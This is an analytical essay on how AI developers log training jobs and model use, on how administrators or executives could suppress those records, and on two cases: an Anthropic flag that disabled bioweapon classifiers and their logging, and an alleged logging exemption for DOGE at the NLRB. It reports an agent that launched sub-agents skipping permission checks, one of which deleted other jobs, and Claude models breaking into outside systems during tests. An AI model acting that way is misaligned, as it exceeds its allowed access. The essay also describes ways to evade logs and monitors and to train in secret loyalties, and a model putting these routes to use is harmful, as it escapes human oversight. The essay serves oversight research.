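# Privileged administrators and control over the logging systems at AI developers

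## Who can switch off the record of a training job

AI developers train their most capable models on clusters, which are large groups of computers that work together. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, and further training can change its behavior. Developers therefore keep logs, which are time-stamped records of who started each training job, which machines it ran on, and who read the weights. Security staff monitor the logs for theft and misuse, and investigators consult them after something goes wrong.

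The developer's own employees run its logging systems. A privileged administrator is a person or account with the highest rights over a computer system. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *privileged user* as anyone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users cannot, and gives "root user" as a synonym. Root is the traditional name, on many operating systems, for the account that can change any setting on a machine, including what the machine records. The log of a training job therefore depends on the good conduct of some of the people whose actions it is supposed to record.

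Little is public about how developers control who can switch off training records. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study by the safety group Apollo Research, acknowledges a "significant information gap" about how companies deploy their own models internally. But OpenAI and Anthropic have partly described their security, and large clusters tend to work in similar ways.

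### From request to deletion

A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model, or train it further on a small set of new examples, first needs permission to use its weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service, AccessManager, that sends each request to the approvers specified in a written policy. Access to storage that holds weights needs more than one approver and expires after a set time. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, describes a similar rule. The employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and wait for a second person to agree.

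Both systems can leave a record of who requested access and who approved it. The people who write the access policy could make that record less complete by giving an account standing access, so that its owner never has to ask, or by classifying a store of weights as less sensitive than it is. OpenAI allows exceptions where research needs them, with other controls to compensate, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work.

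Next the job goes to a scheduler, the program that decides which machines will run it. OpenAI uses Kubernetes, a common open-source system for this, with rules that limit a job's privileges and network access. The scheduler's record is the closest thing a developer has to a register of training jobs. Cluster administrators choose how much detail goes into it. They may also be able to bypass it, because someone with root access to a machine can start work there directly, without creating an entry in the scheduler's record.

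An infrastructure team puts together the standard software for the machines, including the logging agent, a program that records events on each machine and sends them to a central store. If the team leaves the agent out, or nobody enrols the machine, it becomes an unmonitored host, which can do real work but sends nothing to the central store. At OpenAI, more than one person must approve changes to the infrastructure code, and automated checks enforce the expected configuration with every change, usually several times a day. These controls should make it hard to keep a quiet change in place on an enrolled machine, but they don't cover machines that aren't enrolled.

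When a training job starts, it reads the weights, and the storage system can log that read. The storage administrator decides whether it does, and may leave logging off for ordinary reasons, since a busy cluster reads files constantly and recording every read costs money. The log entry may also identify only the job's service account, so someone has to check the scheduler's records to find the person behind the job. If the weights have been copied to the machine's own disk, later reads of that copy do not appear in the storage system's log.

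While the job runs, the logging agent keeps sending events off the machine. An administrator with root access there could stop the agent or narrow what it collects, but could not change or delete events that have already left. This is a major reason for keeping a central store. In that store, however, a machine with a stopped agent can look much like one that is idle or broken, unless someone has set up a check for machines that stop sending events. Network records help tell these cases apart. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's description of its training environment, which includes extra logging of netflow data (which machines exchanged how much traffic) and of the internet names that machines looked up. If the network equipment produces these records, a network administrator could stop them, but someone with only root access to the training machines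 could not.

The central log store has its own administrators, who can discard whole classes of events as they arrive, often to save space. They can also edit or delete stored events unless the store prevents it.

Hardly anyone reads raw logs. Anthropic describes automated analysis of its central log, with alerts for anomalous and suspicious activity, so a person often looks only if an alert fires. The security engineers who write the alert rules could exempt an account or raise a threshold, which would leave the record complete but unread. OpenAI withholds the details of its detection controls. This is reasonable because the details would help an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the rules apply to administrators at all.

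Finally, the record expires after a retention period that somebody sets, perhaps on advice from lawyers or from whoever pays for the storage. If that period ends before anyone becomes suspicious, the evidence is deleted without anyone tampering with it.

### Integrity, completeness and an independent reader

A log has integrity if nobody can alter or remove an entry unnoticed. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing a record before a set date. With a tamper-evident log, anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log (a short code computed from its contents) can detect a later change. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how attackers might tamper with AI models, recommends write-once storage for training data and tamper-proof logs of changes to the software that filters the data.

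It is harder to ensure that a log is complete, meaning that it holds every event it should. Write-once storage doesn't help, because it protects only the entries that reach it. A record can also be incomplete without anyone hiding anything. After a security incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. That monitoring tracks the behaviour of models, not the actions of administrators, but both kinds of record involve a trade-off between coverage and overhead. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new, wider monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing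 used to run the models. Someone who wants to keep a project out of the record can cite figures like that as a plausible reason.

Nobody can establish from the log alone that it is complete. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, warns that auditors may by default be unaware of major training runs that a company has not announced. It recommends that they learn what computing hardware the company has and how the company uses it. An auditor who starts from the hardware can at least ask what each machine was doing in a given week, and so may find a job that is missing from the log.

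A log's reader is independent if the people recorded in it cannot direct that reader. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists external audits and certifications among its safeguards, but such audits generally check whether a company follows its stated security procedures, often on a sample, and an auditor can complete one without reviewing the history of who read the weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to providing an independent reader by proposing outside evaluators who work within a developer and have access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to having them. The proposal is mainly about risks from developers' own use of AI, though it mentions that the evaluators could also cover security measures.

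### One administrator, several, or the leadership

Security standards deal fairly well with an administrator who acts alone. NIST's control on the subject, which CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* reproduces, starts from the problem that privileged people under audit may inhibit the auditing or modify the records. The remedy is to let only some of them manage the logging. Separation of duties is the broader principle: divide a sensitive task so that the people who act are not the people who keep or check the record. Under the rule in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, staff who administer access do not also administer the audit. Open Security Architecture, an online library of such controls, lists stricter options, among them storing the records on a machine with a different operating system and dual authorization, a technical rule that lets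 an action such as deletion go through only when two authorized people approve it. (The US National Security Agency and Google have both turned to two-person rules for their own administrators.)

For the fine-tuning job, this means the cluster administrator who starts unscheduled work cannot also wipe the central store, and the team that runs the store might notice that a machine has stopped sending logs.

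Separation of duties is weaker against administrators who act together. NIST claims only that it reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion". If a cluster administrator and a store administrator cooperate, one can run the job while the other removes the traces, and dual authorization fails if both approvers are involved. Separation still helps, because each additional conspirator might refuse or tell someone.

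Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to the machines that handle the weights or may request temporary access, regardless of skill. By that definition, most administrators of a training cluster are sophisticated insiders. Until Anthropic widened the exclusion on May 14, 2025, it applied only to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The two-party rule for weights still applies to all these insiders, but Anthropic does not promise that its defences as a whole would hold against them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that sophisticated insiders, such as those who collaborate with a foreign intelligence service, are beyond their current defences. Anthropic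 has become more ambitious since 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) envisages controls that reach the chief executive.

A developer's leaders can limit the record of a training job without conspiring with anyone. An executive can order a shorter retention period on legal advice, keep a confidential project out of the central log to prevent leaks, or move the head of the logging team to another post. The administrators who carry out these orders are doing what their employer has authorized, so both approvals required by a dual-authorization rule would be genuine.

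Adding a second team to watch the administrators, and a third to watch the second, means more people must go along with an order from the executives. It does not give anyone the authority to overrule that order, because every team's manager ultimately answers to the same few executives. The chain of watchers ends only with a person or body that the executives cannot direct, such as a regulator, a board willing to act against management, or an outside party that already holds a copy of the log. OpenAI's framework has an element of this. Executives and the chief information security officer may propose changes to the framework, and material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board for oversight. This lets the board see the written rules, but it would also need access to the logs to see what the administrators did under them.

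Despite the recursion, internal logs may still be useful against leaders, because executives rarely administer clusters themselves. They need engineers to carry out an order to switch off logging, and an engineer can refuse, resign or call a journalist.

### Logs and the concentration of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that AI will remove this dependence on other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, they argue that anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and employees to cooperate, and that AI able to do those jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary. Davidson added in episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP that leaders who rely on human helpers have to find justifications the helpers can accept, whereas AI systems could follow instructions with far fewer qualms.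 Inside an AI company, AI systems could administer the cluster and its log on the chief executive's instructions, and an order to leave a job unrecorded might then reach no human who could object.

Forethought most fears a training job that gives a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to advance one person's or group's interests while appearing to serve everyone else. A chief executive could direct AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to their successors. Models with the same loyalty might eventually run parts of a government or an army.

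An attacker could plausibly tamper with a model through fine-tuning. Forethought points out that technical staff fine-tune models frequently and that any such process could produce a model that acts against its published rules. Banerjee and Aarne add that an attacker usually needs inside access to poison the data for the later stages of training, because most of that data is private. They also explain that a changed fingerprint of the weights exposes a swapped model after training, but that fingerprints are of limited use during training because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with. An investigator would therefore have to rely heavily on the record of the job and of the data that went into it.

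Forethought concludes that security must hold against "even the most senior insiders", since executives may already have the permissions they would need or may demand them. It expects some executives to ask for unmonitored access and give respectable reasons, such as productivity or legal liability. Its recommendations include keeping different human teams in charge of different stages of development even after AI could handle them all, storing fingerprints of finished models in several safe places, and ideally giving auditors the training code, its history of changes and the relevant logs.

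The report also concedes that a leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that removal gets harder as safeguards become established, well justified and easy to work with, because other powerful people would lose by the change and would want a reason for it. It adds that many would-be usurpers are probably opportunists, who would never start unless an opportunity came to them. The argument that removal gets harder seems right, but only if somebody notices the removal. Abolishing an access rule annoys people who use it every day, but dropping one group of machines from the central log may annoy nobody, because only the few people who run the log would see the difference. To make that decision harder for a leader, someone outside the chain of command has to expect the records and ask about them when they are missing.

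Banerjee and Aarne write that senior leaders "often have override authority on security controls", can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence internal reviews. They cite no source for the claim about override authority. Their precedents, Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud, involve powerful managers with too little accountability, but do not show how often a chief executive can get a log turned off. They consider foreign states the most likely culprits and insiders moderately likely. Among insiders, they worry about junior engineers as well as executives, because junior engineers have direct access to the training pipeline and attract less attention.

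Both works are arguments about what could happen, and neither documents an AI executive who planted a secret loyalty or suppressed a training log. There is some experimental evidence that secret loyalties are hard to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only query the test models mostly failed to detect deliberately implanted loyalties, while inspection of the training data reliably identified the poisoned examples. Such an inspection is possible only if someone kept the data and recorded which job used it. Researchers can examine the claim about override authority without waiting for more advanced AI, because companies and government agencies have been running logs, and making exceptions to them, for decades.

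## A setting at Anthropic that stopped both blocking and recording for eleven months

One such exception arose by accident at Anthropic, and nobody there noticed it for eleven months. Anthropic gives the details in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, a periodic assessment of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe.

### What the flag turned off

AI developers hire people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgements in training. Anthropic finds many of them through outside vendors, and they work on what it calls human feedback platforms. Their conversations should have passed through classifiers, programs that detect and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the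 classifiers did not run on any traffic from the feedback platforms until April 2026.

The cause was a flag, a setting sent with a request that controls how the system handles it. Anthropic had meant this flag for internal use only. It switched off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers caught. According to the report, as quoted by The Next Web, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

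A developer can have good reasons for a flag that stops the blocking. Its researchers sometimes need a model to answer dangerous questions, if only to test it, and a classifier would get in their way. It is harder to see why the same flag should stop the recording. Logging doesn't interrupt anybody's work, and a reviewer would most want to see the questions from people who are allowed to ask a model about weapons.

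About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even individuals or small groups with limited resources, the weaker kind of attacker Anthropic plans for. According to a footnote in the report, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026. A job in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of a model, would have been enough.

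### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, which the flag did not affect, so it could search them for what the classifiers should have caught. It ran one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message a person had sent during the affected period, with instructions to identify harmful biological content.

Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who were using the same infrastructure. Most of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises, and setting those aside left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. *Anthropic's August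 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

That is reassuring about the typical contractor, but less so about a careful attacker. Subtraction gives 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read 30, or about 8%. If five of the 378 had come from somebody gathering information for a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Anthropic's footnote also names red-teaming as the job an attacker could use to gain access. Sonnet 5 searched the messages that people sent, so it might have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

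The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams are more relevant to the oversight of insiders, but the staff readings that The Next Web describes did not include them. The review therefore did little to check what employees had been asking. Excluding these transcripts made sense in a review of contractors, and the flag was meant for internal use anyway.

The search was possible only because someone had decided to keep the transcripts, presumably since human feedback is training material. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. If the feedback platforms had followed that rule, a search begun at the end of April 2026 would have reached back only to the end of March.

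Anthropic had no second record of another incident in the August report. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. ai.rud.is points out that people found out through the deletion, since no monitoring covered these agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this.

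### The February rating

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026, nine months into the gap, and presented it as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole. The report rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use Anthropic's models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It listed real-time classifiers and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections on the company's stronger models. The contractors on the feedback platforms were in effect exempt, but only their vendors had vetted them.

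In August Anthropic acknowledged that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it changed the February rating to low. The classifiers and the vetting may well have worked as described in the places the assessors considered, but the assessors lacked a full list of the places where people could reach the models. A better log would not have given them that list. An auditor working from a company's own description of its safeguards would probably have made the same mistake.

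Anthropic also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and apply at enormous scale. In another example from the August report, Anthropic misconfigured filters meant to keep certain transcripts of models behaving deceptively out of its training data, and the filters failed for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

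So far, the public evidence on the feedback gap comes from Anthropic's review of itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report but had not done so for this one. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did review the August report's section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

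### An empty log and an unread one

The flag kept the system from writing entries to the classifier log, so nobody had to alter or delete any, and the log itself may have been intact throughout. Neither write-once storage nor a tamper-evident log would have exposed the gap, because the log would also have been empty if nobody on the platform had asked about weapons.

Someone who knew the platforms might still have spotted the problem, because red-teamers used them to ask harmful questions. Sonnet 5's count averages about 34 red-teaming transcripts a month. The original classifiers may have used a different threshold, but they would almost certainly have caught some. A count of flags by source would have shown zero where there should have been dozens. A more direct check is to periodically send a known harmful request through every channel and confirm that it appears in the log.

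A search of raw transcripts can be incomplete too. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic (2026) scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

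Sometimes a record exists but nobody looks at it soon enough. The transcripts of that January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had existed for more than half a year before Anthropic scanned them and recognized what had happened.

An earlier and fuller search could have shortened that delay. With the feedback platforms, however, someone could have read the classifier log every day for eleven months without discovering the problem, because the setting had stopped the recording as well as the blocking.

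Anthropic's monitoring in the first half of 2026 was limited enough to allow delays like this. Its automated monitors checked every exchange from some common kinds of agent, but only 0.2% of much of the other internal traffic involving tool use. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week by hand. ai.rud.is observes that the security-test incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all took place in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

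### Accident and concealment

The loss of the classifier log was an accident. Anthropic says a setting meant for internal use affected other traffic. No published evidence suggests that an administrator or executive ordered this, so the case is not an example of leaders hiding something from their own records.

The incident suggests that doing this deliberately would not have been difficult. One setting stopped both blocking and logging for tens of thousands of people without setting off an alarm that anyone acted on. Someone who wanted to hide the use of a single account would have needed a far smaller exception. They might not even have had to ask for the logging to stop, because with a setting like this one, lifting the blocking for legitimate research would have stopped the logging too. If separate people controlled separate settings, anyone who wanted the logging stopped would at least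 have to ask for that openly.

There may be other ways to stop the blocking and recording. Anthropic concedes that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring of internal use, which it describes only in the unredacted version of the August report. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system found several more weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. The monitors are mainly meant to catch misbehaving models, but an employee who knew how to disable them could presumably do so too.

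The successful search of the transcripts is weak evidence that Anthropic would catch someone who meant to hide. The transcripts survived because nobody was trying to get rid of them. A person with rights over both the flag and the storage could have deleted them, or shortened the retention period and waited for them to expire. Training jobs may be even harder to reconstruct, because a job started outside the scheduler produces no conversation for a model to search later.

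Anthropic's openness calls for the same caution. The company deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing failure, which it did partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gap, according to The Next Web. Other companies may have similar gaps that they have not found or disclosed. But executives who had ordered such a gap would have had every reason to leave that out of the report, and no outsider had a copy of the missing entries, because they were never recorded.

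Someone caught making a deliberate exemption could claim that it was an accident of this kind, since in both cases an investigator would find the wrong flag on some traffic. To tell them apart, the investigator would need a record of who applied the setting, when, on whose approval and for what stated reason. Anthropic's planned central records of critical development work would help if they included changes to logging settings and the people able to make those changes could not edit the records.

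## Accounts allegedly exempted from logging at the US labor board in 2025

At Anthropic, a misapplied setting kept entries out of a log, apparently without anyone ordering it. An employee of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a small US agency that investigates unfair labor practices and runs union elections, has sworn that someone there ordered certain accounts to be kept out of the logs in March 2025. The accounts were allegedly for staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut costs and modernize government technology. The NLRB denies giving DOGE access, and no investigator has published findings on the alleged events.

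The employee, Daniel Berulis, is a cloud administrator. He made his declaration under penalty of perjury on April 14, 2025, as part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025), which his lawyers sent to the Senate Intelligence Committee and the office that handles federal whistleblower complaints. He describes, almost day by day, what an administrator could still see after people with greater access rights had apparently been active in the systems.

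### The instruction of March 3

Berulis says that on March 3 an assistant chief information officer called and passed on instructions not to follow the usual procedure for new accounts. His team was to keep "no logs or records" of the accounts it set up for DOGE staff. Berulis does not name the person who gave the instructions or mention a written version.

The order's scope is also unclear. Taken literally, it covered only the creation of the accounts. NPR, in *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data*, reported more broadly that the DOGE team asked for its activities not to be logged. Even the narrower version would hamper an investigator, who might find a record that an account had copied a file but would find no paperwork showing whose account it was or why it existed.

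In the same call, Berulis says, his team was told to give DOGE any account it requested, help when asked and otherwise stay out of the way. DOGE required what he calls "tenant owner" accounts. A tenant is an organization's whole area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so its owner could read, copy and change essentially everything the NLRB kept there. Even the agency's chief information officer did not have this access. The agency already had roles designed for auditors, who had used them extensively. Those roles did not let anyone make changes, or reach subsystems without approval. Berulis says the suggestion that DOGE use them instead "was not open to discussion".

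The executive order that created DOGE told agency heads to give it full and prompt access to all unclassified records and systems, according to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) An official could honestly have read that as a reason to approve requests quickly. But reading every file doesn't require the ability to alter any of them, and a right of access is no reason to leave the access unrecorded.

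Ordinary administrators worked under much tighter rules. Whenever Berulis needed higher rights, he had to request them through a tool, give a reason and wait for approval, and the rights lasted for a fixed time. The most he could get was the Global Admin role for one hour. He compares a Global Admin to the head of a small company that occupies part of a building, and the tenant owner to the building's owner, who also holds the keys to the data center, the sign-in book and the security cameras.

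Berulis writes that a tenant owner in Microsoft's system can hide machines and storage from other administrators, restrict who sees the logs, send the logs elsewhere and, in some applications, remove them. He says only Microsoft could stop someone who misused those rights. He writes that his own lower level of access did not let him tell which accounts DOGE had used or when they were created.

The one-hour rule resembles the approval systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use for model weights. It probably worked well on Berulis and his colleagues, but it had no effect on an account that somebody created outside the rule on a superior's instructions.

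### Missing records and disabled controls

Over the next week Berulis came across a series of gaps and changes that nobody in his office could explain:

- On March 4 he and two colleagues discussed a trace of a container, a sealed-off environment for running programs, and a storage access key set to expire soon after use. The lead developer later confirmed that the agency's developers did not use containers at all.
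- On March 5 he found a large block of records missing for recently created network resources. A tool that should have been recording network activity was off. He and his colleagues could not find the access and event logs for the same period on NxGen, the agency's case database.
- On March 6 he found that the requirement for multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, no longer applied to mobile devices. Someone had also changed login rules that had stood for over a year. The security staff knew of no approval for this.
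- Around March 10 he noted that several internal alerting and monitoring systems were off, and that one interface was open to the public internet.

He also found signs of unfamiliar accounts. One, whose name began with "DogeSA", seemed to have been created and later removed. A scan with a government security tool found two more with high privileges and no known origin, one of them called "NLRB Admin".

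Either deliberate concealment or years of neglect could have left the systems in this state. An accounting firm examined the agency's security from October 2024 to May 2025, a period that includes the alleged events. The resulting report, the NLRB Office of Inspector General's *National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025), found that the agency had missed two federal deadlines in 2023 for improving event logging. Managers had also postponed the annual review of privileged accounts, which is the check most likely to have made someone explain "NLRB Admin".

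The auditors nonetheless rated the overall security program "effective" and gave it the highest of five grades for detecting problems. Berulis says his colleagues concluded, in meetings that began in March, that they could not detect an insider in real time. Both could be true, because the auditors were scoring the agency against a standard set of measures, not trying to reconstruct the events of one week in March.

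The declaration also seems inconsistent in two places. Berulis argues that all this required higher access rights than nearly anyone in the information office had. He says the only exceptions were the holders of three closely audited accounts, which the office ruled out. Yet he also complains that there were too many generic administrative accounts, that nobody reviewed their use, and that someone could have used them to create or delete other accounts. Second, he reports login attempts from Russia within 15 minutes of the creation of DOGE's accounts, although he could not tell when those accounts were created. He may have learned more as the weeks went by, or he may have inferred the link, so an investigator would want the underlying login records.

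### Traces in the traffic, the bills and people's memories

Berulis could still see how much data had moved. He saw gigabytes leave NxGen, and then a similar spike leave the agency's network through its firewall, the device that controls traffic in and out. The total was about 10 gigabytes. No matching data came in, as it would have during a software update, and he told NPR that nobody had been making backups or moving files for a project that week. Requests to the system that looks up internet addresses rose at the same time. His sworn account puts the increase at about tenfold, which is a safer figure than the thousandfold increase NPR gives.

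The cloud bill had also risen by 8% in a month, although the accompanying report listed no new resources. Berulis thought someone might have created an expensive resource, used it and quickly removed it, or switched existing resources to a more expensive kind of use without approval. On March 19 he noticed further spikes in storage charges, and charges for resources he could no longer find.

Some of his evidence came from colleagues. Application developers mentioned odd activity on NxGen while he was on a call with them. He told NPR that several employees saw a black SUV and a police escort enter the garage when DOGE arrived. The assistant chief information officer who passed on the instruction presumably remembers who gave it.

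These traces survived because systems built for other purposes recorded them. A cloud provider meters its machines to bill for them, whether or not the customer keeps a security log. A firewall can count the data passing through it without identifying the account that sent it. The Russian login attempts left a record because a rule against logins from abroad blocked them. To erase everything, an administrator would have to remember each of these systems and hold rights over all of them, and the people in the garage could still describe what they saw.

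Berulis explains that a tenant owner can set up a separate subscription whose machines do not appear on the other subscriptions' bills, so a careful intruder with those rights might have avoided the 8% rise. If DOGE's engineers did try to hide their work, they did so incompletely. The same gaps and spikes might also have appeared if nobody was hiding anything and several unrelated things went wrong in one week.

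Indirect traces also lack the detail of a log. The ten-gigabyte figure does not show which files left or who sent them, and bills can rise for ordinary reasons. Berulis found that someone had downloaded three outside code libraries, including one for disguising the origin of web requests, but his permissions did not let him see who. He concedes that with the logs missing and the tools off, it is "impossible to definitively prove" what data left. Russ Handorf, a former FBI cyber official who reviewed the technical records for NPR, found them alarming but said that only an investigation could establish who was responsible.

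People can also pressure witnesses. Berulis's lawyers say that on April 7, while they were preparing the disclosure, someone taped a threatening note to his door with drone photographs of him walking in his neighborhood. The lawyers do not know who did it.

Evidence also became harder to retrieve with time, because the tool that showed the downloads could search only the last 30 days of raw data. In the last week of March, the assistant chief information officer for security decided that the agency should report the matter to US-CERT, a federal team that investigates security incidents. Berulis says that instructions to drop the report came on April 3 or 4, but he again does not say who gave them. By April 4, a 30-day search no longer reached DOGE's alleged arrival on March 3. Nobody using the agency's tool could then have repeated that part of Berulis's search, though an outside team could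 perhaps have obtained older data from Microsoft.

The second alleged order may matter more than the first. The agency's chief information officer had taken Berulis seriously. After they spoke on March 7, he formed a group of about ten people that met every Friday and moved money into better detection. These managers apparently wanted to know what had happened. They could improve future logging, but they could not have the existing logs independently reviewed once someone above them had refused.

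### The denials and the inquiries

The NLRB's acting press secretary, Tim Bearese, told NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the agency's systems. He said the agency had looked into Berulis's concerns and "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred". A DOGE representative did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

Agency officials later told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on April 15, 2025, six weeks after the visit that Berulis describes. If they are right, most of his account is wrong. This should be one of the easier points to check, because the building's security staff would have had to let the visitors in, and Azure permissions do not affect garage camera footage or a visitors' book.

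DOGE was certainly at the agency after the story broke. Its representatives held a meeting at headquarters the next day, and NPR's *DOGE assigns staffers to work at agency where it allegedly removed sensitive data* quotes an email telling staff that two of them would be posted there. GAO examined that posting, which lasted from April 16 to July 25. The two asked for access to seven human resources systems, never collected their laptops and, as far as GAO could find, never logged in. GAO did not examine March because the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, was already investigating that period.

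The title of GAO's report is therefore easy to misread as clearing DOGE. According to a footnote in the report, the NLRB deleted the pair's accounts on individual systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them. This stopped GAO from verifying what level of access those accounts had, but it could still check logins to the main network accounts, through which the pair would have reached everything else. A Wired article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), reads the footnote more broadly, taking it to mean that the records of what DOGE staff opened, and when, were gone. The agency created all of the pair's accounts in April or later, so the deletion has little bearing on what happened in March.

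GAO's method would have trouble detecting any accounts that were exempted from logging in March. Its auditors looked for logins by the accounts that the agency had told them about. If staff obeyed an order to leave no record of certain accounts, those accounts would be missing from the agency's list, and a search of every listed account could find no logins even if the missing ones had been used.

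The inspector general, Ruth Blevins, is best placed to settle the matter. NPR (2025) reported in May 2025 that her office had opened an investigation, after the news site FedScoop was refused documents on the ground that they belonged to an open file. According to the Wired article, the investigation was still ongoing in July 2026. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists five open investigations at the end of March 2026 without naming them. It also lists the recommendations on privileged accounts and event logging as outstanding.

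Blevins runs a small office, with one assistant for investigations, one for audits and four auditors, and it depends on the agency it oversees for funding. In December 2025 the agency accepted a $600,000 cut to the office's budget, against a request of $2.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Blevins objected that she could not maintain sufficient oversight without the money, but she reported no attempt to interfere with her independence.

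Congress has mostly written letters. In April 2025 Gerald Connolly, then the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked Blevins and her counterpart at the Labor Department to investigate, according to NPR's *Top House Democrat says DOGE data access at NLRB may be 'technological malfeasance'* (2025). In November 2026 the senior Democrat on another House committee urged the NLRB and other agencies to preserve their records, according to Law360's *House Democrat Urges Labor Agencies To Preserve Records*. That may protect existing records but cannot recover any logs that were never kept. The declaration was also filed as an exhibit in a federal lawsuit in April 2025, which did not establish that it is true.

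Erie Meyer, former chief technology officer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, made a similar allegation, telling NPR that DOGE employees there gave themselves "God-tier" access and turned off auditing and event logs. GAO later reviewed the bureau and five other agencies. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in September, reported that four of them, including the bureau, had not supplied enough information to establish what access DOGE had. The other two did not answer GAO's questions about which systems DOGE could reach. After 18 months of work, Congress's auditors therefore could not check Meyer's account.

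The central claims remain unproven, which are that someone gave the March 3 order and that DOGE staff used tenant-owner accounts, switched off the monitoring and took the data. The evidence for unusual activity on the network is stronger than the evidence about who caused it.

### Would it look the same at an AI developer?

The alleged order would work in much the same way at a company. An executive who wanted an unrecorded account could tell an administrator to create it outside the approval tool. The administrator might suggest a read-only role, and the executive might refuse to discuss it. That refusal would be a reason for suspicion, because someone with an honest reason for wide access can usually accept a record of it.

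In other respects a large AI developer should be better protected than the labor board. Berulis said that his agency had for years lacked the money for insider-threat monitoring, whereas the leading developers employ large security teams and have already automated many of their alerts. Switching off a logging tool at one of these companies would probably set off an alarm. But the company's leadership can order staff to ignore the alarm, and unlike a visiting team, it is still in charge months later when someone asks for the old records.

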